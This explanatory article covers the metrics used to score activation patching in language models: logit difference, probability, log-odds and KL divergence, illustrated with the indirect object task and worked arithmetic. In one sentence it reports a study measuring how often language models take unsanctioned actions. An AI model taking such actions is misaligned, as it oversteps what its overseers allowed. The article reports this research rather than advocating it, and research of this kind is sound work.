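# Choosing effect metrics for activation patching: logit difference, probability and KL divergence

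## What does activation patching measure, and why does it need a metric?

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network are responsible for a given behaviour. A researcher runs a language model on one prompt and stores its activations, the intermediate values the network computes. The researcher then runs the model on a second prompt and overwrites one activation with the value stored from the first run. If the output changes, the overwritten part carried information about whatever differs between the two prompts. The technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) still describes it as a central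 tool in the field.

A language model outputs one score for every entry in its vocabulary, about 50,000 in the GPT-2 family, and a patch changes nearly all of these scores at once. To say that one component matters more than another, a researcher has to reduce these changes to a single number. The rule for doing so is called the metric, and several are in use.

### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in this literature are transformers. At each position in the prompt a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer then adds to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update for layer l as

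h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the contribution of the attention sublayer and m is the contribution of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. The attention term is itself a sum over attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. GPT-2 small, the model behind many of the results below, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

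After the last layer the model rescales the final position's vector (a step called layer norm) and multiplies it by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score per token. These scores are the logits. Softmax turns them into probabilities: if z(t) is the logit of token t, then

P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary.

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only differences between logits affect the output. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1.

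### Three runs

Activation patching usually involves running the model three times. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", whose answer is "Paris", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher stores its activations.
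2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces the activation of one component, say the MLP in layer 15, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes from the altered value.

If the model predicts "Paris" much more strongly in the patched run than in the corrupted run, that one MLP's output was enough to restore some of the clean behaviour. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest and compares the results.

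Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can give different results for the same circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a component that needs two correct inputs at once. Noising either input breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one of them does not restore it.

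What patching can find depends on the pair of prompts. Both sentences above are in English and ask for the location of a landmark. Components that handle the language or the question do the same thing in both runs, so swapping their activations changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead show where the model represents the language. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda adds that his patching experiment tracks where a piece of information travels through the network, but doesn't show what the network computes with it.

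Researchers mostly make corrupted prompts in one of two ways. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key tokens for similar ones of equal length, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Gaussian noise corruption keeps the prompt and adds random noise to the embeddings (the initial vectors) of the key tokens, usually with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. A noised prompt has no correct answer of its own, so it gives the metric no natural alternative, such as "Rome", to compare with "Paris". When Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, they took the alternative answer from the token-replacement version of the prompt.

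### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about metrics comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John, who appears twice, is the subject. A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit (a subset of the model's components) of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Four of these classes recur throughout the literature on metrics.

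- **Duplicate-token heads** (such as 0.1 and 3.0) act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and so register that the name has occurred before.
- **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) act at the end of the sentence. They pick up that signal and steer later heads away from the subject, the S in their name.
- **Name movers** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output, which raises its logit.
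- **Negative name movers** (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names in much the same way but push the logit of the attended name down. Wang and colleagues speculate that this is a form of hedging, which would spare the model a heavy penalty in training when its confident guess is wrong.

The negative name movers are the standard example of a negative component, meaning a component whose normal activity lowers performance on the task. A metric that cannot detect them skews the account of the circuit toward components that raise performance.

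A convenient corrupted prompt for activation patching changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The correct answer to each prompt is then the alternative answer for the other.

A part of the model can matter even when disabling it has a small effect. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the model's score on the task fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been doing little took over the copying.

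### The metrics defined

We write r for the correct answer to the clean prompt and r′ for the alternative answer. The patching effect is the change in the metric relative to the same run without the patch. In denoising, the run without the patch is the corrupted run.

For example, suppose a model's vocabulary is only "Paris", "Rome" and "London". Their logits, in that order, are (4, 1, 0) in the clean run, (1, 4, 0) in the corrupted run and (2, 3, 0) in the patched run. Softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 0.94 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.26 in the patched run.

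| Metric | Value in a single run | Patching effect in denoising | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | P(r) | P_patched(r) − P_corrupted(r) | +0.21 |
| Log-probability | log P(r) | log P_patched(r) − log P_corrupted(r) | +1.72 |
| Logit difference | LD = z(r) − z(r′) | LD_patched − LD_corrupted | +2 |
| Accuracy | Acc = 1 if r has the highest logit, otherwise 0 | Acc_patched − Acc_corrupted | 0 |
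| Rank | number of tokens with a higher logit than r | rank_corrupted − rank_patched | 0 |
| KL divergence | KL = Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)), summing over all tokens t | KL_corrupted − KL_patched | +1.61 |

A positive effect always means that the patch moved the output towards the clean run. KL divergence is zero when a run's next-token distribution matches the clean run's exactly, and it grows as the two distributions differ more, so a helpful patch lowers it. The subtraction is therefore reversed, and the effect is the corrupted run's divergence minus the patched run's. In the example, the divergence falls from 2.67 in the corrupted run to 1.06 in the patched run. Rank needs the same reversal because the top token has rank 0.

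Noising changes the baseline to the clean run, so patching a component that helps the model lowers the probability or logit difference, and patching a negative component raises it. The clean run's KL divergence is zero by definition, so the effect is simply the patched run's divergence from the clean run.

The metrics also require different inputs. Probability, log-probability, accuracy and rank require a correct answer. Logit difference also requires an alternative answer, which someone has to choose. KL divergence requires only the clean run's distribution. The numbers in the last column are in different units, so +2 logits is not directly comparable to +0.21 of probability. Many researchers therefore rescale an effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

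In the example, the patch closed a third of the gap in logit difference, but accuracy and rank did not change because "Rome" stayed ahead.

Metrics also give different impressions of real models before any patching. On more than 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small. The model preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time, yet gave the indirect object a mean probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability presumably went to words that were neither name. For the same model, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy over the whole vocabulary of 79.7%, and *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), reports 92%. These two papers used different sets of prompts, so the choice of metric does not explain all the variation in these figures.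 Still, a reader would conclude that the model had nearly solved the task or that it was guessing, depending on whether they saw only the 99.3% or only the 49%.

### Which studies used which metric

Researchers in the early patching studies each chose a metric to suit their own question. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, were among the first to apply the method to language models. They wanted to know which neurons and heads carry gender bias, so they measured the ratio of two probabilities. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two logits, so the metric was close to logit difference, though Vig and colleagues reported proportional changes in the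 ratio itself.

Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer to look for where GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) stores facts. Across 1,000 factual statements, adding Gaussian noise to the subject lowered that probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. When they tested MLP and attention sublayers separately at that token, the peak effects were 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Their argument that middle-layer MLPs recall facts rests largely on these changes in probability.

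Wang and colleagues used logit difference as their main measure for IOI and also reported the probability of the indirect object. They traced the circuit backwards from the output by looking for heads whose replacement changed the average logit difference. Replacing the name movers caused large drops, while replacing the negative name movers caused large increases.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used KL divergence in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts from the full network and tries removing one connection at a time by patching in its corrupted value. It discards the connection if the divergence from the full model's output rises by less than a set threshold. Conmy and colleagues also listed the metrics used for earlier circuits: logit difference for IOI, a difference in probability for a task about completing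 years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"), and negative log-probability for a task about repeating names. They describe choosing the metric as part of the first step in circuit research, along with choosing the behaviour and the dataset.

Researchers have since partly settled on logit difference. Mueller and colleagues adopted it for their benchmark on Zhang and Nanda's recommendation, while noting that no choice is perfect and that "the metric defines the task". *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes logit difference, with its rescaling, as standard in patching work. This is a convention about what to report, and logit difference may not suit every question.

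The convention matters most when researchers draw conclusions from a plot. Patching every head in GPT-2 small yields 144 effects, which papers typically show as a 12-by-12 grid coloured by effect size. Researchers treat the bright cells as candidates for the circuit and focus later experiments on them. But the colours depend on the metric. Zhang and Nanda plotted the same MLP patches in GPT-2 XL using probability and logit difference, and the last token of the subject stood out more under probability.

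Metrics often agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly the same heads and neurons with KL divergence as with a measure of similarity to an internal vector. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering a model's activations affects its refusals, compared logit difference with a variant of KL divergence and found only marginal differences. In both cases the researchers learned this by computing a second metric, since a heatmap made with one metric doesn't show whether another would highlight the same cells.

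## Why can the same internal change look large or negligible in probability?

Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" on every prompt and leaves all other logits alone. The probability of "Mary" may rise by 46 percentage points on one prompt and by less than 2 on another, because under softmax the size of the rise depends on how likely "Mary" already was.

The effect is easiest to see with only two possible answers, r and r′. Write d for the logit difference z(r) − z(r′) and p for the probability of r. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(z(r)) gives

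p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. It climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at d = 0.

The odds of r against r′, p / (1 − p), equal exp(d). Exponentials turn addition into multiplication, as the *Softmax Regression* chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning* explains, so adding 2 to d multiplies the odds by exp(2), about 7.4, whatever the value of d. This changes odds of 403 to 1 against r to 55 to 1 against, which leaves r very unlikely, but it changes odds of 2.7 to 1 against to 2.7 to 1 in favour, which makes r the top answer.

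A small change in d changes p in proportion to the slope of the curve, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The slope of log p with respect to d is 1 − p, which falls towards zero only as p approaches 1. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh derive the case for any number of classes, where the slope of a class's log-probability with respect to its own logit is still one minus its probability.

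Here is what happens to a component that adds 2 to d from five different starting points:

| d before → after | Probability before → after | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 → −4 | 0.2% → 1.8% | 1.6 points | 1.98 |
| −3 → −1 | 4.7% → 26.9% | 22 points | 1.74 |
| −1 → 1 | 26.9% → 73.1% | 46 points | 1.00 |
| 1 → 3 | 73.1% → 95.3% | 22 points | 0.26 |
| 4 → 6 | 98.2% → 99.8% | 1.6 points | 0.016 |

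Heimersheim and Nanda give a similar range, noting that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 point or by 40.

### How the ranking of two components can reverse

Suppose one component adds 3 to d when d is 4, and another adds 2 when d is −1. The first has the larger effect in logits. But it raises the probability by only 1.7 points, from 98.2% to 99.9%, while the second raises it by 46 points, so ranking by probability would put the second far ahead.

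This reversal can happen only when the starting points differ. If a researcher patches every head into the same corrupted run, and only two answers are possible, all the patches start from the same d and both metrics rank them in the same order. Starting points differ when the researcher compares prompts or adds a patch to a run that already has other patches.

Averaging over prompts can make logit difference and probability rank components differently, even when every prompt has the same starting point. Suppose d is −4 in every corrupted run. Component A adds 2 on every prompt, while component B adds 3 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. A has the larger average effect on logit difference (2 versus 1.5), but B has the larger average effect on probability (12.5 percentage points versus 10.1) because its larger increases reach the steeper part of the curve. Published heatmaps usually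 show such averages, so a disagreement between metrics may reflect how a component's effect varies across prompts.

A real vocabulary adds another complication, since most tokens are neither r nor r′. The probability of r is then

P(r) = [P(r) + P(r′)] / (1 + exp(−d)).

The bracket is the combined probability of the two answers, and d determines only how that probability is split between them. In the IOI figures from Wang, Variengien and colleagues, the logit difference of 3.56 gives "Mary" about 97% of the two names' combined probability, but the two names together have only about half of the total probability.

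### The ceiling

When a probability is close to 1, changes in the logits barely affect either the probability or its logarithm. In the last row of the table, a 2-logit change shifts the log-probability by just 0.016, less than a hundredth of the shift in the first row. Taking the logarithm therefore solves the problem at low probabilities but not at high ones.

In noising experiments, important components can look unimportant when the clean probability is close to 1. Suppose three components each contribute 2 to a clean run with d = 6. Removing any one of them lowers the probability by only 1.6 percentage points. If their effects add, removing all three brings d to 0 and lowers the probability by 50 percentage points, roughly ten times the sum of the separate effects. The gradients that attribution patching relies on are also smaller near a probability of 1, because the probability changes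 little with d there.

With a full vocabulary, the correct token's probability can stay well below 100% even after a competing token is eliminated. In an IOI prompt with the average values for GPT-2 small, "Mary" has a probability of 49% and "John" about 1.4%. A component that suppresses only "John" could eliminate that name and still raise "Mary" by less than one percentage point, because so little probability is freed. The logit difference, however, would keep growing as the logit of "John" fell.

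### The steep middle

The probability rises from 12% to 88% between d = −2 and d = 2, so four logits cover most of its range. If patching successive layers raised d by 1 per layer, from −6 to 6, a plot of logit difference would be a straight line. A plot of probability would stay near zero, rise steeply over about four layers and then level off, and a reader could easily conclude that those four layers retrieve the answer.

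The same distortion appears in heatmaps of separate patches. Starting from d = −4, patches that add 1, 2 and 4 logits raise the probability by 3, 10 and 48 points. The largest effect is four times the smallest in logits but sixteen times in probability. Heimersheim and Nanda call such plots "overly sharp" because they exaggerate effects near a threshold and suppress them elsewhere.

They illustrate this by comparing several metrics across layers for one patching experiment, using GPT-2 medium and the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15, where its logit passes those of the last competitors, and other changes don't affect it. Around layer 17, a modest rise in logit difference corresponds to a large rise in probability. Log-probability is flat after layer 17 and probability after layer 18. Someone looking for the layer where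 the model's answer becomes Paris could pick 15 or 17, depending on which metric they use.

Log-probability flattens as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. This happens a little later than Heimersheim and Nanda say, since they claim that log-probability stops rising meaningfully once the right answer is the top guess. A token can be the top guess with a probability of 30% and still have 1.2 units of log-probability left to gain, and in their own plot the rank settles before the log-probability does. The plot covers a single prompt, so it demonstrates the distortion but not how often it misleads people in practice.

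### The floor

Denoising imposes a limit on how harmful a component can appear. P_patched(r) can't fall below zero, so

effect ≥ −P_corrupted(r).

A patch can't lower the answer's probability by more than the corrupted run gives it, so a corruption that leaves the answer less probability also leaves less room for a negative effect. In Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments with swapped names, the corrupted run gave the original indirect object an average probability of 0.03, so no head could have an average effect below −0.03. This is why the probability metric missed one of the negative name movers. The corresponding limit was −0.13 with Gaussian noise and −0.0005 when all the names were replaced with unrelated ones.

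A low probability has little room to fall because it can't go below zero, but it has plenty of room to rise. From a probability of 0.03, a component that adds 2 to the answer's logit raises the probability by 15.6 points, while one that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 2.6 points. A heatmap of probability changes would show the first effect as six times larger, even though the two logit changes are equal in size. Log-probability has no lower limit, and the second component would lower it by 1.97.

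With noising, by contrast, overwriting a negative component can raise the probability of r by at most 1 − P_clean(r). The increase can therefore be large on an average IOI prompt, but it can be at most one percentage point on a fact that the model completes with 99% confidence.

Low starting probabilities also hide helpful changes. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, added steering vectors to the activations of language models that were judging whether actions were acceptable. The answer "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark examples. Shi therefore measured the effects with a logit difference, arguing that shifts in probability would be negligible there. The study used steering rather than patching, but the curve from logits to probability is flat at the low end in both cases.

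### Log-odds

The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoids both flat ends without requiring a choice of alternative answer. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for a task that pushes answers from one end of the probability scale to the other. Llama-2 chat models were told to complete facts truthfully without using one forbidden word. For the prompt "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", the forbidden word might be "California", the right answer, or "Florida", which leaves the right answer allowed. On average, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than a thousandfold.

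Their argument uses the example of an intervention that raises an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999%. If all other logits stay fixed, the answer's logit has to rise by 9.22, which is a very large change. The log-odds rise by the same amount, but the probability rises by less than one percentage point and the log-probability by only 0.01. In the mirror case, a fall from 1% to 0.0001%, the log-probability falls by nearly as much as the log-odds, but the probability again changes by less than one point.

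The match with the logit is exact for any vocabulary. Let S be the sum of exp(z(u)) over every token u except r. Then P(r) = exp(z(r)) / (exp(z(r)) + S), the odds of r are exp(z(r)) / S, and

log-odds of r = z(r) − log S.

Adding c to z(r) while S stays fixed therefore adds c to the log-odds. If the component changes only the answer's own logit, the table of effects above also applies to a full vocabulary, with log-odds in place of d.

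With two possible answers, log-odds and logit difference are the same number. With more, log-odds compare r with all other tokens combined. In the earlier example with "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the patch raised the log-odds of "Paris" by 1.97 and the logit difference by 2, so the choice of metric hardly mattered. It matters a lot on the average IOI prompt, where a probability of 49% gives log-odds of about zero but the logit difference is 3.56. A head that raised the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally would increase the log-odds of "Mary" and leave the logit difference unchanged.

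Adding effects on this scale also has a statistical justification. Vaintrob's *Logits, Log Odds and Loss for Parallel Circuits* shows that the right way to combine well-calibrated forecasters with independent information is to multiply their odds, which means adding their log-odds. If the odds start even and each of three forecasters supplies evidence worth 2 to 1, the first raises the probability from 50% to 67%, the second to 80% and the third to 89%. Their evidence is equally strong, but the gains in probability shrink from 17 points to 13 to 9. Vaintrob suggests that networks often combine parallel circuits in this way, by summing logits, but notes that this is not a theorem.

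*Forbidden Facts* partly tests whether separate effects on log-odds add up. The study split the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model into 1,057 components that write to the final position. It swapped individual components' contributions between paired prompts, without recomputing the other components, and ranked each component by its average effect on the log-odds. Swapping the top 35 suppressed the right answer as strongly as swapping all of them. The separate effects roughly added up for small groups of components, and did so better in the larger models, but for larger groups the sum fell short of the joint effect. Log-odds therefore make contributions easier to add, but don't guarantee that the sum matches the joint effect.

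Later studies use similar names for different quantities. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) reports a score called ODDS, which is built from the ratio of two tokens' probabilities before and after an intervention and equals the change in logit difference. The study treats values near 0 as no effect, 3 to 6 as emerging or moderate, and above 8 as strong. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) modifies the score for negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context. The modified score follows one word across two inputs, because whether the grammar permits "ever" doesn't depend on which other word might have appeared. It has a ceiling because it sums changes in log-probability, though a word that is rarely near-certain will rarely reach it.

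The preference for odds also appears outside activation patching. *Propensity Inference* (2026) measures how features of an environment change the rate at which language models take unsanctioned actions. It treats rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% as approximately equal, because each roughly doubles the odds.

### What probability is good for

People who use a language model usually see its output rather than its logits. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts patch activations, explains that the model takes its output token from the probability distribution. If the model samples directly from that distribution, a rise of 46 percentage points means the answer appears in 46 more of every 100 attempts. The component that added 3 logits at d = 4 would change fewer than two of those attempts, so ranking it second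 is right for a question about visible behaviour.

Probability also shows when a contrast concerns tokens that the model would hardly ever produce. With the same logit difference of 2, the gap between two answers is 69 percentage points if they together hold 90% of the probability, but only 0.8 points if they hold 1%. Partly for this reason, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the difference in probability alongside the difference in logits in *Beyond Patching*. They note that the probability difference always lies between −1 and 1 and consider it easier to compare across prompts. They also use it where many answers are correct, such as any year after a given date, because the probabilities of all the valid answers can be summed.

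How large a change in probability looks also depends on how the researcher combines probabilities across words. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) compared metrics on four models for a task with roughly 400 to 450 animate nouns and as many inanimate ones. The authors found probability more direct to interpret but numerically compressed, and chose the average logit difference. Some of that compression comes from averaging. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so the mean over 450 nouns cannot exceed about 0.002, even if the model assigns all its probability to animate nouns. Summing over each set would have restored the usual scale, though probabilities near 0 or 1 would still respond little to changes in the logits.

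A given change in logits has no fixed effect on behaviour. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) counts an intervention as effective if it moves the logit difference by at least 0.2 in the intended direction, but acknowledges that nobody has established how large the shift must be. With two possible answers, a shift of 0.2 logits changes the probability by about 5 percentage points at 50% and 0.2 points at 99%. Shi's steering moved the logit difference by an average of 0.6 to 2.9, depending on the type of question, but overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%.

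Measuring relative changes in probability removes the compression at low probabilities but not the compression near 1. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) divides the drop in an answer's probability by the probability that remains after the patch. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 therefore scores 17, as does a fall from 0.090 to 0.005. But a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores only 0.1, even though it is a change of 2.4 logits.

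Small changes near certainty can also matter when a model has many users. The rise from 98.2% to 99.9% cuts errors about twentyfold, from roughly 18,000 to 900 per million attempts, even though it looks trivial in a heatmap.

Some patching studies still use probability. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) scores its denoising experiments by how much they change a probability difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models fail to count characters, uses logit difference to attribute behaviour to components, and then a probability gap to show how far the model has shifted from the correct count to the wrong one.

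## What is the case for logit difference, and when does it mislead?

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference over probability for locating components, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust it most when several metrics disagree. Nanda co-wrote both papers, so the endorsements are not independent. Most of the case for logit difference is arithmetic that a reader can check without running a model.

### The arithmetic

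Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log P(r) = z(r) − log Σ exp(z(u)), summing over every token u in the vocabulary.

The second term is the same for every answer, so subtracting the formula for r′ cancels it:

log P(r) − log P(r′) = z(r) − z(r′).

Logit difference and log-probability difference are therefore the same metric. Measuring only one answer works less well. A single logit has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit raises it without changing the output. A single log-probability has a fixed baseline, but it is normalized over the vocabulary, so it changes when any likely token's logit changes.

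Cancelling that sum also makes the metric nearly linear in the model's activations. Let x be the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, and let w(t) be the vector in the unembedding that produces the logit of token t. The final layer norm centres x, divides it by its standard deviation s, and applies a learned scale and shift. Apart from the division, these steps are linear up to a constant, so researchers can fold them into w(t). The logit of t is then w(t) · x / s plus a constant, and

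LD = v · x / s + constant, where v = w(r) − w(r′).

Logit difference thus measures how far x extends in one fixed direction, v. And because x is the sum of the initial embedding and everything the attention heads and MLPs have added to it, x = Σ c(i), the difference splits into one term per component:

LD = Σ v · c(i) / s + constant.

Suppose v · c(i) is 30, 15 and −10 for three components, s is 10 and the constant is zero. Dividing by s gives contributions of 3, 1.5 and −1, which add up to a logit difference of 3.5. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution. It takes one ordinary run and no patching.

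The formula isn't linear, because s depends on x. The usual remedy, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes, is to treat s as fixed at its value in that run. The terms then add up exactly to the logit difference the model produced. Errors appear only when someone uses a term to predict the effect of changing the component. Probability and log-probability can't be split into a sum of terms this way, because both depend on the exponentials of all the logits.

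Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logit difference is the natural unit for a transformer. They imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI prompt, where the repeated name is the wrong answer, this adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the rest of the model does. They say a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference, but can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points. They allow for exceptions, such as a component whose output depends on the logit difference it receives from earlier layers.

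Logit difference can also take any value, so it has no floor or ceiling to distort results as probability does. A negative component can lower it as far as a helpful one can raise it. Zhang and Nanda used it to detect both negative name movers in their swapped-name experiments.

### Effects that both answers share

Zhang and Nanda's main argument for logit difference uses a hypothetical head that raises the logits of all names. The head makes the model more likely to output a name but doesn't help determine whether that name is Mary or John, so they would leave it out of the IOI circuit.

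Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Mary", 0 for "John" and 2 for "the". The logit difference between the names is 2, and "Mary" has a probability of 0.47. If the head adds 1 to the logits of both names, the logits become 3, 1 and 2. The logit difference is still 2, but the probability of "Mary" rises to 0.67 as the probability of "the" falls. A heatmap of probability changes would show a large effect for a head that contributes nothing to the choice of name.

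If a name is the likely next word in both the clean and corrupted prompts, the head does the same thing in both runs, and patching it has no effect under any metric, as Zhang and Nanda acknowledge. Logit difference helps when the corruption also changes whether a name is likely, or when a patch in an earlier layer disturbs the head.

Removing shared effects also helps only if the researcher doesn't want to study them. Someone asking how the model recognises that a name should come next would want to find this head. They could compare "Mary" with "the" instead, and the head would raise the logit difference from 0 to 1.

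### Do the contributions add up?

Removing a component often lowers a token's logit by less than the component's direct logit attribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2. They call the 0.3 difference self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, but its size varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

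Part of the explanation is the division by s. Let S be the scaling factor before the patch and S′ the factor after it. For a head in the last layer with nothing downstream, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in a single logit. The same formula holds for a difference of logits:

change in LD = (S/S′ − 1) · LD + (S/S′) · (change in the head's own contribution).

The first term rescales the existing logit difference. Suppose a head directly contributes 0.3 to a logit difference of 6, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.05. The first term is then +0.30 and the second is −0.315, so the logit difference falls by only 0.015 and the head appears to have almost no effect.

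Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scaling factor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with an activation from unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. They estimate that normalization may account for around 30% of self-repair.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They subtracted each head's output from the final residual stream of GPT-2 small, recomputed the normalization, and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with the estimate from direct logit attribution. Over 1,000 passages, the average error was 49% of the average true effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work without layer norm, the error fell to zero, which confirms that normalization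 caused it. They measured the logit of a single token, and the error may be smaller for a logit difference, because the parts that the two logits share cancel and leave less for the rescaling to multiply.

The other source of self-repair is later components that react to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have encouraged backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% for how much of the lost effect such backups restore. The remaining 30% is usually still large enough to see.

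Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of these components constantly oppose the earlier component, and do so less as its signal weakens, rather than acting as backups. They had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict and varied the strength of that signal in steps. Of 81 downstream units, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach showed the same proportional change, and all seven opposed the signal.

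This is the exception that Heimersheim and Nanda allowed for, and it is evidently not rare. It can make patching effects non-additive. Suppose component A adds 2 to the logit difference, and component B adds minus half of whatever A adds, so −1. Their direct contributions sum to 1, which is the model's logit difference. Removing A lowers the logit difference by only 1, because B's contribution disappears too. Removing B raises it by 1. The two patching effects sum to zero, yet removing both components lowers the logit difference by 1.

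So the effects of separate patches need not add up, even though direct contributions do. Changing the metric doesn't solve this, because later components react to a patch no matter which metric the researcher uses. Summing the cells of a patching heatmap therefore won't necessarily recover the circuit's behaviour.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda found. Differences between their interventions may account for much of the gap. Deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream, but Ahmad and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its value on the opposite statement, which need not have that effect. If so, this is another reason to patch between matched prompts instead of inserting zeros.

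Direct contributions sum to the right total, but they can also mislead when later heads erase an earlier head's output. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which this happens to head 0.2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote vectors pointing the opposite way and together removed about 91% of what head 0.2 had written.

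For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution showed head 0.2 favouring "bottom" over "top". But the head's apparent contribution stayed the same when researchers gave it unrelated text as input, so it was not using the prompt to choose the word. The researchers advise testing prompts with different correct answers, so that accidental contributions average out, and checking the attribution against activation patching. The result concerns one head in one small model, and how common such erasure is in larger models remains unclear.

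### When a patch breaks the model

Logit difference can give a false positive in denoising, because denoising starts from a run in which the model prefers the wrong answer. Suppose the difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model so that all tokens get the same logit brings the difference to 0, which is halfway from −3 to +3. The patched component would appear to restore half of the behaviour, even though the model can no longer predict anything.

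Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend looking at each answer separately. Suppose "John" had a probability of 49% in the corrupted run and "Mary" 2.4%. If the patch spreads probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, each name gets 0.002%. The log-probability of "Mary" falls by 7.1 and that of "John" by 10.1, but the logit difference shows only that "John" fell by 3 more. A patch that restored the behaviour would have made "Mary" more likely, so the separate figures show that this one did not.

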